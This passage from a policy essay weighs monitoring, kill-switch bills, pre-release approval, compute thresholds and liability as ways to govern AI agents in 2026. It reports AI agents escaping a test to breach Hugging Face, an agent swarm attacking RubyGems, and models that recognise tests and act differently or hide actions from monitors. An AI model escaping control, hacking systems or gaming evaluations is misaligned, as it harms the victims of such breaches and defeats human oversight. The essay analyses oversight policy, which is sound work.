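Monitoring by AI assumes that the monitor is good at recognising danger and does not share the blind spots of the AI agent it watches. The second assumption is doubtful if one company trained both on similar data. The monitor can reduce the number of people needed, but someone still has to decide how to respond to its warnings and have time to do so.

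### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

A shutdown requirement avoids the staffing problem because nobody has to review every action, which may be part of its appeal to lawmakers. California's SB-1047, vetoed in 2024, contained a shutdown requirement, and several more followed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The sponsors' text, dated 13 July, covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, the company offers it to third parties, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts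 and shut the system down entirely.

The company would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days of learning of it. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. It also includes cases with no damage, such as a system that interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or conceals its actions from a monitor. Once DHS determines that an incident has occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

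The sponsors describe the bill more broadly than its text supports. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as an answer to the Hugging Face breach, but the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got out, but the requirement that the company offer the system to third parties would still be an obstacle. The announcement also describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", while the emergency clause applies only after an incident.

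Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that such an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused, saying another study would mean more delay. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later. A separate bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology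 write standards for controlling AI agents, which might give a kill-switch law some technical content.

A New York City bill would make it unlawful to market, sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Each violation could cost up to $25,000. The council was still considering the bill in early October. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026) objects that the bill amounts to a permit system for every AI tool sold in the city and would hit startups hardest. How fair this objection is depends on which models the final definition covers. Gioino (2026) reports in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, denies wanting to stifle innovation.

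The states have not gone as far. Governor Kathy Hochul suggested in September that New York State may need a kill switch too, following California's lead (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered officials to develop safeguards for AI the state buys and to consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Some private buyers are ahead of the law and have begun asking AI vendors for similar powers in their contracts, TechTarget reports.

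All these proposals assume that somebody can find every running copy of the system. This is plausible for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, which is mainly what the Lieu–Moran bill covers, but false for an open-weight model. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it" first. Her objection is strong against a general duty to switch off "AI" but much weaker against a duty to be able to stop one hosted model. New York's rule would also have to make clear which operator must have the switch and what it must turn off, because a shop using another firm's model can disconnect its own chatbot but can't stop the model.

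A kill switch also requires someone to notice trouble in time. The 15-day reporting limit is too long for DHS to rely on in a fast-moving incident, so almost everything in the first hours would depend on the company's own alarms. Kennedy still thinks the company should be in charge. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, as quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). His approach depends on a company shutting down its own product promptly, at its own expense, on uncertain evidence. The House bill relies less on companies to do this, but it depends on DHS being able to judge an incident it learns about second-hand.

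Shutting down an AI system can also cause damage. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warned in ITPro that businesses could lose whole workflows overnight. The House bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, along with milder measures such as slowing the system down or moving users to an earlier version. The timetable is less well planned, because DHS would have to issue its shutdown rule within 90 days of enactment but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to carry out a shutdown.

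Supporters compare the switch to brakes. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which backs the House bill, argues that developers able to stop their agents will deploy them faster and in more valuable markets. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, which is evidence that the idea is popular, but not that it would work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled switches, but Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, calls a switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon made a similar point about long-term safety, though he wants slower development rather than better monitors.

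Gates's point is not an argument against having a switch, since monitoring is of little use to a company that cannot act on a warning. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security makes the more modest claim that a switch would give developers an emergency baseline to meet. His claim is easier to defend than the brakes comparison, because the person at an AI kill switch, unlike a driver watching the road, may learn of the danger from a victim. On 26 November the Lieu–Moran bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress began in January.

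### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who cannot prevent harm may still be useful to an employer, who can blame the supervisor when harm occurs. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A nominal supervisor takes the blame for a failure, which protects the company that designed the system.

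In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, and Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But they also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the well-known tendency of people to pay less attention when watching a machine that rarely errs. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

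An employee assigned to approve the actions of a thousand agents would have a better excuse than Vasquez, because they would have only a fraction of a second to review each action. That excuse might be harder to prove, since the log would list the employee's name beside each approved action but not how little time they had to review it.

To avoid this, the company should first have to prove that the supervision works. Green proposes that before an agency relies on human supervisors, it should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the supervisors can do the job. A company could collect some of this evidence by planting harmless errors among an agent's proposed actions, much as airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags to measure whether screeners notice them. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the company should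 change the system rather than retrain or dismiss the reviewers.

The workload also has to be manageable for the reviewer. The invented company could let its agents do reversible work freely but require approval before they send money, delete records or contact outsiders. If one action in a hundred needs approval, five reviewers can spend the full 30 seconds on each. This depends on sorting actions correctly, but it is easier to tell whether an action sends money than whether it is dangerous. When no reviewer is free, the agent should wait, so that a staff shortage delays work instead of making it less safe. The log should also record what the reviewer saw and how long she had, so that an investigator can tell whether she was careless or had an impossible task.

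## Approval before release

Pre-release approval means that a company may not sell or publish a product until a regulator has examined evidence of its safety and approved it. The regulator can take weeks or months to decide, before any customer depends on the system, whereas someone supervising an AI agent may have a few seconds to judge an action. Licensing is broader, since a government can license a company or an activity as well as a product. With AI, a government could license the release of a model, the training of one, or the company that does both.

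People usually call this approach "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, made the comparison in 2026, when the White House was considering whether to require government clearance before certain frontier models were released.

### How a drug gets approved

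In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though the FDA had only 60 days to object. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress gave the agency 180 days and also required trials showing that drugs worked. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, opens with this history and suggests that AI may now be where drugs were in 1937.

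A drug company first studies toxicity and dosing, then runs several phases of clinical trials with thousands of patients. It submits all the results, and a team of FDA experts takes 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug. The agency continues to monitor the drug after approval.

This procedure suits drugs because the formula stays the same, so patients take what the trial tested. Trial patients also respond much as later patients do, and hardly anyone outside a trial takes a drug before the company may sell it. Approving AI in the same way therefore assumes a fixed product, a test that predicts behaviour in use, and a clear moment of release.

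### The case for licensing frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) contains the best-known argument for licensing and is one of the five proposals that CSET examined. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper notes that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

It is hard to know what a new model can do. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. A general-purpose model could be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all. Once the model is in use, its safeguards may fail, because users keep finding prompts that get around them. Dangerous abilities can also spread to people whom no regulator can reach. In February 2023 Meta let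 researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

Suppose a developer releases a model without knowing that it can help someone make a biological weapon. By the time anyone finds out, copies may be everywhere, and a fine would not remove them. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* similarly argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is catastrophic.

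Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards and reporting duties to come before licensing, and thought that licensing the AI systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. In their view, licences would be justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only if other methods looked inadequate. They also warned that rules made too early could become hard to change, slow safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead.

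### Where the drug comparison is weak

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They think simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI poorly.

Approving AI systems the way regulators approve drugs is difficult, partly because it is hard to define the product. Evaluators also face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put a probability on the harm or even list the possible harms. Researchers running a drug trial can count outcomes such as heart attacks, but AI evaluators may not know which outcomes to count. Harm from an AI system may also spread, whereas a drug's side effects are usually limited to the patient who took it. Responsibility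 is shared among developers, deployers and others, so the company applying for approval does not control everything that affects the system's safety.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They think regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests. Anderljung and colleagues also want better tests first. Supporters and sceptics disagree mostly about whether good tests will arrive before dangerous models do. Someone who expects the models first may prefer a flawed approval system to none.

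### A product that keeps changing

An AI model can become more capable after its release even if nobody alters its weights. Anderljung and colleagues note that users found models solved problems better when asked to think step by step. Giving a model a calculator and a search engine also helps. Developers can also change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it on extra examples for a particular task, and some let their customers do this too.

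It is therefore unclear what the regulator should approve. If it approves only the weights, it may pass a model that is harmless in a chat window but dangerous as an agent with access to a bank account. If it approves the whole system, every new tool could require another application. Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose and patients combine drugs in ways no trial tested. The problem is greater for AI because connecting a model to a new tool can give it abilities it lacked when it was approved.

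A bill in the House of Representatives, the American AI Security Act, tries to deal with this by requiring a new review after "substantial modifications". According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, each review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer that made a substantial change every month would always have one or two versions waiting for review, some of them containing repairs. To avoid these delays, the developer would have a good reason to call its changes insubstantial. A customer who connects the model to new tools might not trigger a review, because that may not count as modifying the model.

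*Certified Safe* proposes a more flexible arrangement, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A successful applicant would receive a "model deployment card" stating the conditions under which it may legally release the model, plus instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. If those conditions specified which tools the model may use, the regulator would at least have a definite system to test. The developer could enforce the conditions for a model running on its own computers, but not for an open-weight model.

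### Harm before the release date

A law that applies only at release would not yet have covered the unreleased research model that was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach. Even so, the incident led lawmakers to call for mandatory testing before deployment, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A testing requirement might have led to more tests of the kind that went wrong, unless it also set rules for how to run them.

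Anderljung and colleagues had expected something like this. They pointed out that thieves can steal a model before its release, that developers use models internally while still testing them, and that a company might never release a model because it is worth more as an internal research tool. They therefore considered a licence for development as well. A developer might have to show that it can protect the model from theft and assess the risks before training starts. This has precedents in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights and laboratories must register with the government to hold certain dangerous pathogens.

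The plan in *Certified Safe* begins even earlier, when a developer applies for permission to train a model. The developer would submit a timetable and estimates of how the model's abilities will grow, and the regulator would verify the developer's security. During training, the two would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The regulator would allow release only after the experiments had shown that the model met the requirements. But the first major obstacle the plan lists is deployment without permission, including inside the company. A developer can start using a finished model on its own computers without any shipment or sale for an inspector to notice.

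The release date matters most for open-weight models. A developer cannot take back published weights, so checking the model beforehand may be the only chance to prevent harm, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model that the regulator approved by mistake. But an American regulator would have no authority over a foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad, and Americans could still download them.

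### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an AI agent does something seriously wrong in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and testers give it 300 runs. Each run has a 0.9999 chance of going well, so the chance that all 300 do, and the agent passes, is 0.9999^300, or about 97 per cent. If customers then run it 10 million times, the fault will appear about 1,000 times.

After *n* runs without a fault, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 clean runs, that limit is 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs, and 1 in a million requires about 3 million.

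Completing 30,000 runs in a 30-day review would mean doing 1,000 a day. If each run took ten hours, a little over 400 copies of the agent would have to work around the clock, which a large developer could afford. Somebody would still have to find the faults in 30,000 long records, probably with the help of an imperfect AI monitor.

Testers can also look for faults deliberately, by giving the agent conflicting instructions or leaving a password where it shouldn't be. This finds rare faults much faster than random runs. However, if the search finds nothing, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because nobody knows how often users will create similar situations. The rule also fails if a model recognises the test and behaves differently, the growing problem that Bengio and colleagues described.

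Drug trials have the same statistical problem. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of missing a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000. Regulators accept this because they can watch for problems after approval, and because rare side effects usually harm patients one at a time. A rare fault in an AI agent may be much worse if a single run can damage systems that thousands of people use.

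### Compute thresholds

No agency could give every AI model a review like this, so lawmakers need a way to choose. Most proposals rely at least partly on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

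A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but fall below the thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of these laws requires approval before release. Their thresholds trigger lighter duties, such as evaluations or published safety plans, but a licensing law could use them in the same way.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though with a wide margin of error. At that rate, roughly a threefold improvement each year, a developer could match the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. The two-year figure is well below the EU's line, although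 the model would be just as capable.

This matters most if the threshold is meant to catch a particular ability, such as helping to make a weapon, because the model trained with less computing power is just as dangerous and the law no longer covers it. It matters less if the concern is abilities that nobody has seen before, since the law should then apply to the largest new models, and researchers will have had two years to study the older ability. The formula also counts only the initial training. California's law includes later training by the developer, but not the computing power a model uses while answering.

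Sara Hooker, one of the 24 contributors to the 2023 licensing paper, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for thresholds to work well. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Regulators can measure compute before a model exists and check it against outside records. Since compute is expensive, a threshold also exempts most small companies. Heim and Koessler would use thresholds only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would base the choice of safety measures on evaluations and other evidence.

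This defence is persuasive as long as someone can correct the filter. Anderljung and colleagues also treated compute as a starting point and expected regulators to refine the definition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make that difficult. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the bill's 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. If efficiency triples each year, a two-year delay would let through equally capable models trained with a ninth of the compute.

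### The costs of approval

Drug regulation also offers evidence of what happens when approval is too strict. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments. His study helped start a long argument about "drug lag", the extra years that American patients waited for medicines already available in Europe. The law probably does not explain the whole decline, since the number had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. But at least some patients must have suffered or died while waiting for drugs that worked.

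Drug regulators have an incentive to err toward delay, because people blame them more readily for deaths from an approved drug than for deaths while a drug awaits approval. An AI regulator would face the same pressure. Delay could even reduce safety, because a model that finds security flaws in software helps people repair them as well as exploit them.

Approval can also keep new companies out of the market. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and a two-month wait over billions of dollars in sales, while a new company may run out of money. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, and a high compute threshold would exempt many of them. The risk to new companies is still a reason for caution when leading companies call for licensing requirements, as Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2023 before changing his position.

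A third drawback is false assurance. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Almost a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a special safety notice. Only three were withdrawn, but the FDA clearly had not known all the risks when it approved the treatments. The median time from approval to the first such event was more than four years. Developers often replace a frontier AI model within a year, which leaves much less time to discover what the tests missed.

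Short deadlines may make matters worse. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA approvals piled up just before the agency's deadlines, and that drugs approved at those times had more safety problems later. The study can't rule out every other explanation. Still, an agency reviewing an unfamiliar AI model in 30 days would be under more pressure than one reviewing a drug in 6 to 10 months.

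### Approval proposals in 2026

The United States has no general law requiring approval. Under a voluntary arrangement created by an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by promising not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

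How voluntary this was in practice is disputed. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce the rule and shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter restrictions. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA for AI"*, calls this a licensing system in disguise. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, he also opposes FDA-style approval, but points out that a law passed by Congress would at least bring stated criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal. The Fable case supports his point, because the public never learned what made the model too dangerous or what later made it safe enough.

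An opposite complaint came from Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, while the administration was still working on the order: a review that cannot stop a release is not meaningful oversight. Several proposals would give the government more power than the order does, in very different amounts:

| Proposal | Who reviews the model | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 (in force) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None required |
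| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Developers must take part in testing before release |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Details still under negotiation | Government could block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Release goes ahead unless a federal judge stops it |

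The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory and require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Compulsory testing does not by itself require a model to pass. The Senate draft goes further by letting the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators want to combine this power with a duty of care for AI companies and to override state AI laws.

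Anthropic's draft would allow the government to stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to act, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft would prevent another improvised ban like the one on Fable, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in avoiding. It would also require the government to prove an imminent danger, whereas drug approval requires the company to provide evidence of safety.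 A model would therefore be released under Anthropic's draft even if the tests were too weak to settle the question, while a drug-style regulator could refuse permission.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, would not require approval before release. It would require large developers to disclose the risks they assessed before releasing a model and to pay for independent audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In May, an advocacy group proposed using the government's power as a customer by barring models that fail a security review from federal contracts, according to Miami Herald's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. This proposal would not stop a company from selling a dangerous model to other customers.

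In early December, Congress still had no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a law, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats, who want stronger rules, will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

Of the bills already introduced, the American AI Security Act comes closest to drug approval. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Gottheimer wants the NSA to review models before release because, he argues, outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. The reviews would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so an agent's tendency to ignore instructions would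 matter mainly if it affected one of those abilities. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The American drug law of 1938 similarly let a company sell its drug unless the FDA objected in time. Congress dropped that rule in 1962, after thalidomide, and has required FDA approval ever since.

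## Liability after harm

Liability law lets a company release a product without official approval, but makes it pay if the product injures someone. A court acts only after the harm, usually because a victim has sued. The threat of paying should influence the company earlier, while it is deciding how careful to be.

American law gives victims three main kinds of claim, one of which is negligence. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), an account of a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion, lists what a victim must prove for negligence: the company had a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable precautions, and the failure caused an injury that the law recognises. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand offered a rough test of what is reasonable. A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. A $10,000 lock that removes a 1 in 100 chance of a $5 million theft prevents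 $50,000 of harm on average, so a company that leaves it off fails the test.

Product liability depends on whether the product had a defective design, a manufacturing flaw or an inadequate warning, rather than on the maker's conduct. The victim first has to persuade the court that AI software is a product. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character Technologies in 2025. In practice, design claims often depend on whether a safer design was reasonable, which makes them resemble negligence claims.

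Strict liability removes the question of care. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbours' broken windows however careful it was.

All three are attractive because no official has to know how to make AI safe. A regulator writing rules for isolating a dangerous test must know what good isolation looks like. A company that expects to pay for an escape can look for the cheapest effective method itself, and it already has the engineers and the test records. Strict liability requires the least technical judgment from officials, because the court only has to decide whether the system caused the harm. In a negligence case, a judge or jury still has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, so the court must answer the technical question instead of an agency.

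Liability works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to a defendant who can pay for it.

### Bills in Congress and New York

Senator Josh Hawley, who also wants compulsory testing of frontier models, argues that an AI agent is a product like any other. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said at a Senate hearing in September 2026. He also predicted at the hearing that developers would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

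On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an offence, including an attempted one. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison.

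*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability, but the bill is milder. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing if its agent broke into a hospital anyway, which makes the rule for developers close to negligence. The rule for operators may cause trouble because recklessness is a state of mind, normally that of ignoring a known risk, and a court would need to know whether the operator or the agent has to be reckless. Hawley's summary, that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", suggests that it is the operator.

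On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still describing the bill as something that might pass. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece against the idea, had doubted that any such proposal could get through so late in this Congress. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

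Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, covers far more than hacking. It would class AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn and strict liability among the possible claims against developers. A deployer could be liable for misusing a system or altering it without permission, but could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's guide to the bill, a foreign developer would also have to name someone in the United States who could receive a lawsuit. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a separate draft on 7 October to make it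 easier to sue developers.

New York City's council is also considering a right to sue. As Shore News Network describes the proposal, people harmed by foreseeable misuse of an AI system could sue a company that had failed to take reasonable precautions. Oswald Feliz, who chairs the council's public safety committee, called it one of the most important guardrails in the council's package, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. The proposal had not become law after the council's hearing on 5 October. Its wording fits a chatbot that helps a fraudster better than an agent that breaks into a company by itself, because the second case may not involve misuse by anyone.

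### Why hacking laws fit agents badly

The federal hacking law prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. These rules work when a person does the hacking, but an agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish a task. The developer didn't want the break-in and may not have known about it. A prosecutor can't charge the agent because it is not a legal person, and the law has no settled way to decide whether it "intended" anything.

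The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company can't easily disown its AI agent's actions. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, and lost. But a court that attributes an agent's act to the company still has to look elsewhere for the company's intention.

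A liability rule that depends on what a developer knew can also discourage it from monitoring its agents, because recording everything they do creates evidence of what it knew. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces this incentive, but a victim would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that Congress should make AI developers strictly liable for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). He thinks existing law can do a good deal. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he pointed to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive practices, and praised the common law's ability to adapt.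 But he expects years of confusing cases, and warned that criminal laws written for human offenders may fail for lack of intent.

Ohm's case is strong for agents because the evidence of carelessness is mostly inside the developer's company. Under strict liability, a hospital would not have to find out how the developer trained the agent or which warnings the developer's staff ignored, but it would still have to show where the agent came from. Ohm's limits would also exclude some expensive harm. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so strict liability would apply only if a court considered a platform for AI models to be critical infrastructure.

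### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over that breach in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody had to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

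California's hacking law applies to a person who "knowingly" enters a computer system without permission. LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach combines this law with section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that, under this section, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But removing that defence does not prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. LASST seems to have seen this difficulty, because the suit also claims that OpenAI knew about rogue behaviour before the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the breach serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

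The other difficulty is showing that LASST itself was injured, since it knows of no agent that has hacked it. It is suing under California's unfair competition law and says the breach forced it to divert resources from its normal work to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. But section 1714.46 concerns harm to the plaintiff, and OpenAI may argue that spending resources to explain another organization's breach is not that kind of harm.

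Even if LASST won completely, the case would not test whether the prospect of paying damages makes developers careful, because LASST is not asking for damages. It wants a court order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and changes how the company develops AI. The company with the obvious claim for damages has chosen not to make one, which can happen whenever victims have business reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

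Many victims may not know they have a claim. In May 2026 an attack flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers only later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and that OpenAI was investigating. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worries that companies never report many such incidents.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

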